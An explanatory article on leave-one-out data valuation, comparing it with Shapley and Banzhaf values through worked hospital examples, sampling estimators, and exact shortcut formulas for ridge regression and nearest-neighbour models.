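# Leave-one-out as a measure of what single training examples or clients contribute to a model

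## What does leave-one-out measure?

Leave-one-out is a data valuation method that scores how much one piece of training data contributes to a machine learning model. Someone trains the model once on all the data and once without that piece, then compares the two models on the same test. The score is the difference between their results. The piece can be a single example, such as one labelled photograph, or everything that one organisation supplied. Practitioners of data valuation use such scores to find mislabelled or harmful examples and to work out what data suppliers should receive.

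A hospital is building a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using its own records and those of two partner hospitals. One of its patients wants to withdraw, and the hospital wants to know what that patient's record adds to the model. Because partnerships cost money, it also wants to know what each partner adds. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, start from a similar case, in which 1,000 patients have given their medical histories to train a model of heart disease and the question is how to compensate each of them. They point out that the question makes sense only for a given training set, learning algorithm (the procedure that turns a training set into a model) and measure of performance.

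Performance here means performance on validation data, which are examples with known answers that the developers keep out of training. For any set S of training data, the utility U(S) is the performance, on the validation data, of the model that the algorithm produces from S. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, write this as U(S) = acc(A(S)): apply the algorithm A to S, then measure the accuracy of the result. Call whatever might be left out a contributor, whether it is one patient's record or a whole hospital. Contributor i's marginal contribution to a set S is the change in utility when i joins it, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). The leave-one-out value is i's marginal contribution to the set of all the others. With D for the full training set,

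$$v(i) = U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Suppose the validation data are 1,000 X-rays, half showing pneumonia, and utility is the percentage that the model classifies correctly. Here are invented figures for every pool that hospitals A, B and C could form.

| Hospitals in the training set | Utility (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|
| none (guessing) | 50 |
| A | 70 |
| B | 68 |
| C | 60 |
| A and B | 84 |
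| A and C | 76 |
| B and C | 74 |
| A, B and C | 80 |

Hospital A's leave-one-out value is 80 − 74 = 6, B's is 80 − 76 = 4, and C's is 80 − 84 = −4. These values are in the units of the utility, in this case percentage points of accuracy. A positive value means the model does worse without the contributor, and a negative value means it does better.

Single records produce much smaller numbers. If the full model classifies 800 of 1,000 X-rays correctly and the model trained without one patient's record classifies 799 correctly, that record scores 0.1 percentage points, the smallest positive value possible with 1,000 images. A record that shifts the model's probabilities slightly without changing any of its 1,000 answers scores exactly zero. For this reason, people often replace accuracy with the loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answers. Lower loss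 is better, so helpful data still score above zero if the utility is the negative of the loss. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) instead subtracts the loss without the example from the loss with it, so a helpful example gets a negative value.

Negative values in the sense of the table also occur with real hospitals. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, training models on one collection and then on that collection plus a second. Both versions were tested on patients from both sources. With only two collections in the pool, the change in performance is the second collection's leave-one-out value. The paper measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups, the sick and the healthy patients at each hospital. Adding the second collection lowered it in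 43% of settings. The paper's explanation is that diseases are more common in some collections than in others (pneumonia ranges from 1.3% to 6.8%) and that the images carry traces of their source, so the model learns to use the hospital as evidence of disease. An average over all patients can hide this damage, so the same collection could well have a negative value under one utility and a positive one under another.

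### What the value depends on

None of these numbers is a property of the record or hospital alone, as its size is. Ghorbani and Zou state that a data value depends on the algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data.

A record's leave-one-out effect depends on the algorithm, and the same record can matter a good deal to one model and not at all to another. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by a vote among the k most similar training examples, so removing a record can change only the predictions it voted on. In logistic regression, every record influences the same set of weights, so removing any one record can shift every prediction slightly.

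The rest of the training data matters just as much. In the table, C's records raise accuracy by 6 points when they join A's alone, and lower it by 4 when they join A's and B's. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found a similar effect in intensive care data from 12 American hospitals. They trained models to predict deaths and measured them by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. Adding hospital 443's data to hospital 243's raised the AUC on 243's patients by 0.08. Adding the same data to hospital 420's lowered the AUC on 420's patients by 0.01. Both the companion data and the test patients changed between these two cases, so we can't tell which made the difference, but the results do show that the contribution of hospital 443's data isn't fixed.

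Leave-one-out values also depend on the validation data, which are easy to forget because the model isn't trained on them. Both leave-one-out and Shapley values (explained below) are calculated from differences in U, and the validation data are part of U. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of the validation examples while keeping the training data and the model the same. The Shapley values of the training examples shrank towards zero, and fewer of them were positive. Shen, Yang and Liu attribute this to slightly displaced validation examples having different nearest neighbours in the training set, so that different training examples get the credit for classifying them. Because they studied only Shapley values for nearest-neighbour models, their results don't show how much leave-one-out values would change, least of all for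 a neural network.

Even without noise, the choice of validation set can change a record's value. Jahagirdar, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set*, computed Shapley-type values for 1,000 census records using five validation sets of 200 records each, all drawn at random from the same source. Many records had a positive value under one validation set and a negative value under another. They also deliberately skewed the validation set in a test with five data suppliers of different sizes. When half of the validation set matched one supplier's data, the largest supplier fell from the highest value to a very low one. Whoever picks the validation data therefore has considerable power over the scores, and Sim, Xu and Low, in *Data Valuation in Machine Learning*, remark that it may be hard in practice to find a validation set on which all the data owners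 agree.

Results also vary with the choice of metric. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, ranked training examples by Shapley value twice, once with accuracy as the utility and once with F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, the agreement ranged from 0.95 on one data set to −0.47 on another. Diehl and Wilson (2025) point out in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that a leave-one-out ranking stays the same under any rescaling of the metric that keeps better models ahead of worse ones, whereas a Shapley ranking may not. This is because all contributors share the term U(D), so their leave-one-out order depends only on U(D∖{i}). Switching from mean squared error to its square root, for instance, changes the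 leave-one-out values but not their ranking. Switching from accuracy to F1 can change the ranking, because the two metrics can disagree about which model is better.

### Effects on one prediction, and cross-validation

Two other quantities that come from removing an example and retraining are easy to mistake for the leave-one-out value.

Leave-one-out can measure a training example's effect on a single prediction. For example, a doctor may want to know which past cases led the model to call a particular X-ray pneumonia. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) defines the ideal answer as the change in the loss on that one case when the developers retrain the model without the training examples in question. If overall performance is measured as the negative of the average validation loss, an example's leave-one-out value is the average of its effects on the individual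 validation examples. Positive and negative effects can cancel in this average, so a record that helps the model with elderly patients and harms it with children can have a value near zero and still decide the prediction for a particular child.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is older and better known than leave-one-out valuation. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (2026) describes it as fitting the model to all observations but one, evaluating it on the omitted one, and repeating this across the sample. The average of the results estimates how well the method will predict new cases. Valuation uses the same retrained models but tests them differently. It compares the model trained without patient i with the full model on a fixed validation set, whereas cross-validation tests the model trained without patient i on patient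 i. If that model diagnoses patient i badly, the patient is unusual, but this alone does not show whether their record improves the diagnosis of anyone else.

The distinction is clearer when whole hospitals are left out. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with three medical centres. When patients from all three appear in both training and test data, accuracy is 93.0%. When each centre in turn is left out of training and its patients are used as the test set, the pooled accuracy is 76.7%, and accuracy for the third centre is only 61.0%. So a model trained on the first two centres predicts poorly for patients at the third. The 61.0% does not measure how much the third centre's records would add to a model for the other two.

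The terminology is confusing. Wang and Jia call the leave-one-out value the "LOO error", which sounds like a cross-validation result, and *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) acknowledges that the name more commonly refers to cross-validation. Jahagirdar and colleagues combine the two by using the cross-validation score of S as U(S) and computing data values from it, which avoids the need for a validation set. The "leave-one-out baseline" in policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning, is unrelated to both. It is the mean reward of the other sampled outputs, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains, and is used to reduce the variance of the training signal.

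### The Shapley value

The main rival of leave-one-out comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data. With n contributors in D, and |S| for the number of contributors in S, the Shapley value of i is

$$\phi(i) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \right].$$

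The square bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size as S among the other contributors, so dividing by it averages the marginal contributions within each size. The factor 1/n then averages over the n possible sizes, from the empty set to the set of all other contributors. (Ghorbani and Zou leave an arbitrary constant in place of 1/n, which affects the scale of the values but not their order.) *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) also gives an equivalent description, in which the contributors arrive one at a time and i's value is the change in utility when i arrives, averaged over all possible orders.

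Hospital C alone raises accuracy from 50 to 60, a contribution of 10. It adds 6 to A and 6 to B, so its average contribution to one other hospital is 6. It contributes −4 when added to A and B together. C's value is the average of 10, 6 and −4, which is 4. The same steps give 14 for A and 12 for B. The three values add up to 30, the whole gain from 50 to 80, whereas the leave-one-out values of 6, 4 and −4 add up to 6.

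C is worth 4 points by one measure and −4 by the other because the two measures weight its marginal contributions differently. Both are semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions in which a set's weight depends only on its size. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest set, so C's leave-one-out value is the last of the three terms in its Shapley average. With three contributors, that set gets a third of the weight in the Shapley value. With 1,000 patients, it gets a thousandth, and the rest goes to smaller sets, whose models the hospital would never consider using.

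### Why it became the usual baseline

Researchers routinely compare new data valuation methods with leave-one-out, partly because the score is easy to state and requires only one retraining per contributor, while the exact Shapley value requires a model for every possible subset. Fu and colleagues call leave-one-out retraining the "most direct and conceptually faithful" approach to data valuation, and treat most alternatives as approximations of it.

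Leave-one-out also avoids the need to assign a utility to very small data sets. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a least-squares regression on 1,000 records with 100 variables. Below 100 records the method has no unique solution, but a Shapley value needs a utility for those sets too, so the analyst must invent one, perhaps by changing the method for small sets or by treating them as worthless. On a credit data set, the choice of which small sets to count as untrained moved the median person's payout by about five times the average payout. Leave-one-out needs only the models trained on 1,000 and 999 records, both of which are well defined.

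The better reason is that the definition fits a decision people face. A patient withdraws consent, or a partner hospital leaves the consortium, and everyone else stays. The leave-one-out value is then the performance lost when the developers retrain, apart from variation due to randomness in training. This holds for only one departure at a time. In the table, losing both B and C would lower hospital A's accuracy from 80 to 70, even though their values, 4 and −4, add up to zero.

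## How many trainings does it take, compared with Shapley values?

Leave-one-out takes n + 1 trainings to score n contributors, one on all the data and one without each contributor. The exact Shapley value needs the utility of every possible set of contributors, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 trainings because the empty set needs none. For the three hospitals, that is four trainings against seven, but the gap widens fast as n grows.

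| Contributors | Trainings for leave-one-out | Utilities for exact Shapley values | Time for the exact Shapley values, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 30 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 | about 2,040 years |

Each additional contributor adds one training to leave-one-out but doubles the number of trainings needed for exact Shapley values. The exact calculation could be feasible for ten hospitals, but for 1,000 patients the number of sets to train on has 302 digits.

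This count can't be reduced if the utility is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn U(S) is to train on S and test the result. Every set has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula, so the values can't be determined if even one utility is missing. Fewer trainings can be enough when the utility has a known structure. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, a formula gives the Shapley values without any retraining. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another case, in training language models on people's preferences between answers. Under idealised assumptions, training one model on each data source is enough to work out the utility of any combination of sources. The 2ⁿ utilities still have to be calculated or sampled, but without a new training for each.

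The number of trainings, n + 1, grows in proportion to n, but the total time grows faster because each training also takes longer with more data. Suppose a model takes one minute to train on 1,000 patient records. Computing all 1,000 leave-one-out values then takes 1,001 minutes, or about 17 hours. If training time is proportional to the number of records, 10,000 records take 10,001 trainings of ten minutes each, which is 69 days. Ten times the data takes about a hundred times as long, and longer still for algorithms whose training time grows faster than the number of records. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, call the computation prohibitive for large data sets and large models.

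Leave-one-out trainings don't depend on each other, so anyone with enough machines can run them in parallel. Scoring groups instead of individuals reduces the number of trainings. Ghorbani and Zou sorted the patients in a training set of 60,000 hospital records into 146 groups by age, gender and race, and estimated a Shapley value for each group. Leave-one-out on the same groups would take 147 trainings instead of 60,001, but it wouldn't give each patient a score.

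### Permutation sampling

With more than a few dozen contributors, people estimate Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. The standard method, permutation sampling, averages over a random selection of arrival orders instead of all of them.

1. Put the contributors in a random order.
2. Train a model on the first contributor's data, then on the first two, and so on up to the full set.
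3. Credit each contributor with the change in utility when it arrives.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each contributor's credits.

If the hospitals are added in the order B, C, A, accuracy goes from 50 to 68, 74 and 80, so B gets 18 points and C and A get 6 each. In the order A, B, C, it goes from 50 to 70, 84 and 80, so A gets 20, B gets 14 and C gets −4. Averaging these two orders gives 13 for A, 16 for B and 1 for C. Averaging all six possible orders gives the exact Shapley values, which are 14 for A, 12 for B and 4 for C.

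*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to get closer to the exact Shapley values with the same number of orders. A simple one is to pair each random order with its reverse, so that whatever arrives late in one arrives early in the other. For the hospitals, the order A, B, C and its reverse give 13, 14 and 3, which is closer to the exact values than the result from the two unrelated orders.

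Each random order requires about n trainings. For 1,000 patients and 1,000 orders, that is about a million trainings, which would take 1.9 years at one minute each, compared with 17 hours for leave-one-out. This overstates the gap somewhat, because most of the models train on only part of the data. If training time is proportional to the number of records, the average training takes half a minute and the total is a little under a year.

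Even that buys little precision for single records. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives the number of orders m that is enough to put one contributor's estimate within ε of its true value with probability 1 − δ:

$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where r is the width of the range in which the contributor's marginal contributions lie. Suppose a patient's record never changes accuracy by more than 5 points in either direction, so that r is 10 points. With 1,000 orders and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.43 points. But if 1,000 patients share a gain of 30 points, the average Shapley value is 0.03 points. The true error is usually well below the guarantee, since few marginal contributions come near the ends of the range, but halving it always takes four times as many orders.

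*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) guarantees that (2r²n/ε²) ln(2n/δ) orders keep the total error across all n values (the square root of the summed squared errors) below ε, where r is now the range of the utility. Since each order takes n trainings, the number of trainings grows as n² log n. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) attributes one of the factors of n to inefficient use of the trained models, since each is used in at most two estimates, those for the contributor who has just arrived and the one who arrives next.

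### Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number of trainings by stopping early. As a training set grows, one more example usually changes the performance less, and a finite test set can't measure very small changes. They draw new test sets at random from the existing one to estimate how much the score varies by chance, and they set a tolerance based on that variation. Then they go through each random order as before, but compare the current score with U(D) at every step. Once the gap is smaller than the tolerance, they stop training for that order and give the remaining examples zero credit in it.

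Stopping early saves a lot of time because it skips the slowest trainings. If the algorithm stops after the first 250 of 1,000 patients in every order, and training time is proportional to the number of records, the job shrinks from just under a year to about three weeks. In Ghorbani and Zou's tests on synthetic data, stopping after a quarter of each order gave a ranking that correlated at about 0.8 with the untruncated one. They could check their estimates against exact Shapley values only on data sets of 4 to 14 examples, where the correlation was between 0.984 and 0.995. This supports the method but is weak evidence of its accuracy for 1,000 patients. Wu and colleagues found that the method could handle about 1,000 examples with simple models such as logistic regression, but did not finish in a reasonable time for larger data sets and deep networks.

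Truncation also removes the part of the Shapley value that is closest to leave-one-out. With a tolerance of 5 points, the hospital order A, B, C stops after B, because the score of 84 for A and B is within 5 points of the full pool's 80. Hospital C then gets zero instead of −4, so the estimate misses the harm C does to the full pool. A truncated Shapley value therefore mostly reflects what a contributor adds to small data sets.

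Ghorbani and Zou also propose a variant, Gradient Shapley, that needs only one short training per order. It updates a single model on one example at a time and credits each example with the change in performance after its update. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the truncated ones in predicting breast cancer, but only 0.62 for a small neural network that classified images of clothes.

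### Making every training count for every example

Another kind of estimator avoids the waste in permutation sampling by using every training run for every patient. In each run, a coin toss for each patient decides whether to include them, and the model trained on the included patients is scored for utility. After many runs, each patient's contribution is estimated as the average utility of the runs that included them minus the average utility of the runs that did not.

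The hospital example can show the arithmetic with one training run on each of the eight possible sets. The four sets with C have accuracies of 60, 76, 74 and 80, which average 72.5. The four without C have 50, 70, 68 and 84, which average 68. The 4.5-point difference is C's Banzhaf value, the average of its marginal contributions with every set weighted equally.

This works because the coin for patient i is tossed independently of the others, so the runs with i and the runs without i have, on average, the same mix of other patients. Wang and Jia introduced the estimator for data valuation in *Data Banzhaf*, under the name "maximum sample reuse". They also show why it doesn't easily give Shapley values. Coin tosses rarely produce very small or very large sets, so those sets would need enormous weights to count as much as the Shapley value requires, which makes the calculation numerically unstable.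 No other distribution for drawing the sets makes the plain difference of averages equal the Shapley value either.

Jia and colleagues had earlier come close with a method based on group testing, a technique for finding defective items by testing them in batches. The method draws mostly very small and very large sets of examples. Comparing the runs that contain example i but not j with those that contain j but not i gives the difference between the two Shapley values. In theory this takes about n(log n)² trainings instead of n² log n. But runs that contain both examples, or neither, don't help with that comparison. By the formula in Wang and Jia's note, only about 13% of runs are useful for a given pair among 1,000 examples. They also report that in several experiments the method did no better than permutation sampling.

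For the Banzhaf estimator, Wang and Jia prove that with m runs, and a utility between 0 and 1, the probability that any of the n estimates is off by ε or more is at most

$$5n \, e^{-m\varepsilon^2/32}.$$

Solving for m gives (32/ε²) ln(5n/δ) runs for a failure probability of δ, so the number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of contributors, n. Estimating each Banzhaf value separately, with its own random sets, would multiply the number of runs by about n. To bound the total error across all n values, as the guarantee for permutation sampling does, the estimator needs on the order of n log n runs.

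Leave-one-out measures what a record adds to all the other records, whereas the Banzhaf value mostly measures what it adds to about half the data. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) gives the Banzhaf weights on set sizes, which follow the distribution of the number of heads in n − 1 coin tosses. With 1,000 patients, 95% of that weight falls on sets of roughly 470 to 530.

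Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, adapted the idea to get closer to the full data set. They estimated how much each training image changes the probability, over the randomness of training, that a classifier gets a particular test image right. Leaving out one image at a time takes about n/σ² trainings for n images and a standard error of σ, which is 5 million for 50,000 images and an error of 0.1. Instead, they trained on random subsets containing 70% of the images and compared the runs with and without each image. They used 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs, and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has more than a million. Their error bound works out at about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.049 for ImageNet.

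Two runs of the whole procedure on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 trainings each, tested how stable the results were. They found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs in which one training image raised the accuracy on one test image by at least 0.15. About 82% of the pairs from each run also appeared in the other.

Larger subsets come closer to the true leave-one-out effect, but leave fewer runs without any given image. Of 4,000 runs, about 1,200 exclude each image if the subsets hold 70% of the data, and only about 40 do at 99%. If every subset has n − 1 images, each run leaves out exactly one, and the method becomes leave-one-out, with its n trainings. Feldman and Zhang's subsets are all the same size, so a run without image i has another image in its place, and strictly they compare i with a random substitute. This makes little difference with 35,000 images in each subset.

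Feldman and Zhang remark that with subsets of half the data, their measure would be close to the Shapley value, but the average over uniformly random subsets that they describe is the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value gives only a small share of its weight to subsets of about half the data.

They also tried to make each training faster by training a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then retraining only its last layer for each subset. This cut training time by a factor of 720, but they found only 38 memorised images, against 18,099 with full training, because the other layers had already learned from every image.

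### Is leave-one-out the cheap option?

Leave-one-out clearly takes fewer trainings than permutation sampling. Whether it also takes fewer than the include-minus-exclude estimators is less clear, and depends on how small an effect matters.

For a margin of 5 percentage points of accuracy at 95% confidence, Wang and Jia's bound requires about 147,000 training runs with 1,000 records and about 236,000 with a million. Leave-one-out takes 1,001 runs for the smaller data set and 1,000,001 for the larger, about four times as many as the bound requires there. Each leave-one-out run also takes more compute, because its model trains on nearly all the data, while the estimator's models train on half.

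But a margin of 5 points is useless for ordinary records, whose values are much smaller and keep shrinking as the data set grows. For differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound on leave-one-out values that falls as the data set grows, and falls faster than their bound for Shapley values. If the limit on one example's effect is inversely proportional to the size of the data set, the Shapley bound for 1,000 examples is about 7.5 times as high as the leave-one-out bound.

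If typical values fall as 1/n, the margin of error must fall at the same rate to tell good records from bad ones, and the number of runs required grows as n² log n instead of log n. For 1,000 records and a margin of 0.1 points, the bound requires 368 million runs. Worst-case bounds overstate the number needed, and in practice people use far fewer runs. Wang and Jia used 50,000 to value 2,000 images, which is still 25 times as many as leave-one-out needs at one training per image.

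Feldman and Zhang's fixed margin makes sense because they looked for large effects on single test images. A photograph of a rare kind of object can decide whether the model recognises a similar one, however many photographs of other things the data set contains. On ImageNet they found 1,462 test images that were influenced this strongly, 1,298 of them by just one training image. They used 2,000 trainings, while leave-one-out would need more than a million, even with only one per training image.

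All of this assumes that training on the same data always gives the same model, as it does for logistic regression trained to convergence. Then n + 1 trainings give exact leave-one-out values, and no sampling method can match that. Neural networks usually come out slightly different with each seed, so leave-one-out needs repeated trainings too. By Feldman and Zhang's count, it then takes n/σ² trainings, while their subsampled version takes about 1/σ². As effects shrink, both methods need a smaller σ, so leave-one-out still takes about n times as many trainings. However, the subsampled version measures what an example adds to 70% of the data, which is often more than it adds to the full data set.

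## When can every value be computed without retraining?

For some models, one training run on the full data is enough to compute all n leave-one-out values exactly. The main cases are linear regression and nearest-neighbour prediction, where a short formula gives the model that training would have produced without a particular record. Some other learners need more than one run, but far fewer than n.

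### Least squares and ridge regression

Suppose the hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay, using a list of measurements for each patient. Least squares picks the coefficients β that make the sum of squared errors on the training data as small as possible. Write patient i's measurements as a column xᵢ and their stay as yᵢ, and let A be the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over all patients and b the sum of xⱼyⱼ. The fitted coefficients solve Aβ = b. Removing patient i takes one term out of each sum, so the new coefficients β₋ᵢ solve

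$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)\,\beta_{-i} = b - x_i y_i.$$

Moving the xᵢ terms to the right-hand side and multiplying by the inverse of A gives

$$\beta_{-i} = \beta - A^{-1}x_i\, r_i, \qquad r_i = y_i - x_i^\top \beta_{-i}.$$

Here rᵢ is the omitted-point residual, the error that the model trained without patient i makes on patient i. It still contains the unknown β₋ᵢ, but multiplying the equation by xᵢᵀ and subtracting both sides from yᵢ leaves rᵢ = eᵢ + hᵢrᵢ. In this equation eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ is the ordinary residual of the full model, and hᵢ = xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ is patient i's leverage. Solving for rᵢ,

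$$r_i = \frac{e_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad \beta_{-i} = \beta - \frac{A^{-1}x_i\, e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Everything on the right-hand sides comes from the full fit. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives the same update from the Sherman–Morrison identity, which gives the inverse of a matrix after one such term is removed.

A simple example is a line through the origin, y = βx, fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4). The sum of x² is A = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and the sum of xy is b = 1 + 4 + 12 = 17, so the slope is 17/14, or about 1.214. At x = 3 the line predicts 3.643, so the residual is 0.357. The third point has leverage 9/14, or 0.643, so its omitted-point residual is 0.357/(1 − 0.643) = 1, and the slope without it is 17/14 − 3/14 = 1. Refitting on the other two points gives the same slope, since both lie exactly on y = x. That line predicts 3 at x = 3, where the true value is 4.

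*Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) gives a neater argument, due to Golub, Heath and Wahba, for why the formula holds. If the third point is put back at (3, 3), which is on the two-point line, the slope stays at 1 because the new point adds no error. Least-squares predictions are linear in the outcomes, and the prediction at x = 3 rises by 0.643 for each unit increase in the point's y value. Raising that value from 3 to 4 therefore raises the prediction from 3 to 3.643, leaving a residual of 0.357. Leverage is the share of a change in a point's own outcome that shows up in the model's prediction for that point.

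To turn this into a leave-one-out value, we can use one validation point, x = 2 and y = 2, and let the utility be the negative squared error. The line fitted to all the points predicts 2.429, so U(D) is −0.184. Without the third point, the line predicts exactly 2 and the utility is 0, so the third point's value is −0.184. The point is harmful here because it pulls the line above the correct value at x = 2.

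| Training point | Leverage | Residual | Omitted-point residual | Slope without it | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.071 | −0.214 | −0.231 | 1.231 | 0.029 |
| (2, 2) | 0.286 | −0.429 | −0.600 | 1.300 | 0.176 |
| (3, 4) | 0.643 | 0.357 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.184 |

The third point has a smaller residual than the second, so a search for odd records by residual would pick the wrong one. The third point also isn't harmful for every validation point. Its value would be +0.87 with a validation point at x = 3 and y = 4. Averaging the squared omitted-point residuals gives the leave-one-out cross-validation error.

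A record's leverage h depends only on the features, and *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes it as a measure of whether the record's features are outliers among the others. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so they average 0.11 in a model with an intercept, 10 predictors and 100 records. In Tipton's simulations of that size, skewed predictors raised the largest leverage to 0.68. A record with that leverage has a residual about three times as large when it is left out of the fit as when it is included. Influence functions, a common approximation for larger models, lack the factor 1/(1 − h) in least squares, as *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows, so they understate the effect of high-leverage records.

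The formula fails when a leverage equals 1. This happens, for example, if the model has a separate coefficient for each hospital and one hospital supplied a single patient. The model fits that patient perfectly, so the formula becomes 0/0. Refitting wouldn't help, because without that patient there are no data to estimate the hospital's coefficient.

With 1,000 records and 100 features, building A takes about 10 million multiplications, so 1,000 refits from scratch would take about 10 billion. Computing all 1,000 updated sets of coefficients from one fit takes about 20 million, including building A. Testing them on the validation data takes the same amount of computation either way.

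Ridge regression keeps the coefficients small by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of their squares. The same derivation holds with A + λI in place of A, where I is the identity matrix, and any positive λ keeps every leverage below 1 as long as the penalty covers all the coefficients. With λ = 1, the three points give a slope of 17/15, or 1.133, and removing the third point gives 5/6, or 0.833. The formula agrees, with a residual of 0.6, a leverage of 0.6 and an omitted-point residual of 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. On the validation point at x = 2, the third point's value is now +0.04, so a modest change to the learning algorithm has made a harmful record helpful. The penalty makes both lines less steep, and the line fitted without the third point now falls too low at x = 2.

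The ridge shortcut can be inexact because of how the software sets the penalty or scales the features. Many programs minimise the average error rather than the total, so the penalty in the formula is nλ before the removal and (n − 1)λ after it. With λ = 1/3 in the example, the full fit is the same as before, but the true slope without the third point is 0.882, while the shortcut gives 0.833. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) corrects this by fitting the full data once more with the penalty (n − 1)λ and applying the formula to that fit, which works for every record. If the program divides each feature by its standard deviation in the training data, removing a record also changes the divisor, which the shortcut ignores. If the program handles an intercept by centring the features first, each leverage only needs an extra 1/n, as *A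 New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) shows.

The approach also works when there are more features than records, as with genetic data. Without a penalty, such a model can fit every training record exactly, so every residual is 0, every leverage is 1 and the formula breaks down. Hastie gives a version that survives for the solution with the smallest coefficients. With K for the n × n matrix of inner products between records and no intercept in the model, the omitted-point residual is

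$$r_i = \frac{(K^{-1}y)_i}{(K^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

A hospital could use these formulas on a pneumonia model by taking image features from a network trained elsewhere and fitting a ridge regression on top. The values would be exact for that last layer, but they wouldn't measure a record's effect on a network that learns its own features. In that setting, Feldman and Zhang's last-layer shortcut missed nearly all the memorised images. Logistic regression, the more usual choice for yes-or-no answers, has no such exact formula because its counterpart of A changes with the coefficients.

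### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour model has no training to repeat, since it just stores the data. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) defines the model's utility on one validation example as the share of the K nearest training examples that have the same label as that example. The utility of the full training set is then (m₁ + … + m_K)/K, where mᵢ is 1 if the i-th nearest training example has that label and 0 otherwise.

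If one of the K neighbours leaves, example K + 1 takes its place. If any other example leaves, nothing changes. The formula that Wu and colleagues give for the leave-one-out value follows directly:

$$v(i) = \begin{cases} (m_i - m_{K+1})/K & \text{if } i \le K, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Jia and colleagues found that the exact Shapley values are almost as easy to compute. Their method starts from the farthest example, N, and works inwards:

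$$s_N = \frac{m_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K, i)}{i}.$$

The recursion works because examples i and i + 1 are next to each other in the ranking. When either is added to a set of other examples that already has K or more nearer than both, it gets no vote, so the two marginal contributions are equal. If the set has fewer than K nearer examples, either one would get a vote, and their contributions differ by (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/K. Under the Shapley weights, the number of the i − 1 nearer examples already in the set is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1, so it is below K with probability min(K, i)/i. The recursion starts from the farthest example, which gets a vote worth m_N/K only if it is among the first K examples added in random order, and this has probability K/N.

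Suppose the training set has five X-rays, numbered from nearest to farthest from the validation X-ray, and K is 3. The first, third and fourth have the same label as the validation X-ray, and the second and fifth don't. Two of the three nearest match, so U(D) is 2/3. Removing the second X-ray brings the fourth into the nearest three, which raises the utility to 1, so the second X-ray's leave-one-out value is −1/3. Removing the first or the third also brings in the fourth, but one match replaces another, so the utility stays the same and the value is 0.

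The fifth X-ray has a Shapley value of 0/5 = 0. The fourth gets 0 + (1/3)(3/4) = 0.25, and the third gets the same because its label matches too. The second gets 0.25 − 1/3 = −0.083, and the first gets −0.083 + 1/3 = 0.25. The values add up to 2/3, the utility of the full set.

| X-ray, nearest first | Label matches | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value | Shapley value, revised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
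| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.250 | 0.233 |
| 2 | no | −0.333 | −0.083 | −0.308 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 0.250 | 0.233 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 0.250 | 0.233 |
| 5 | no | 0 | 0 | −0.225 |

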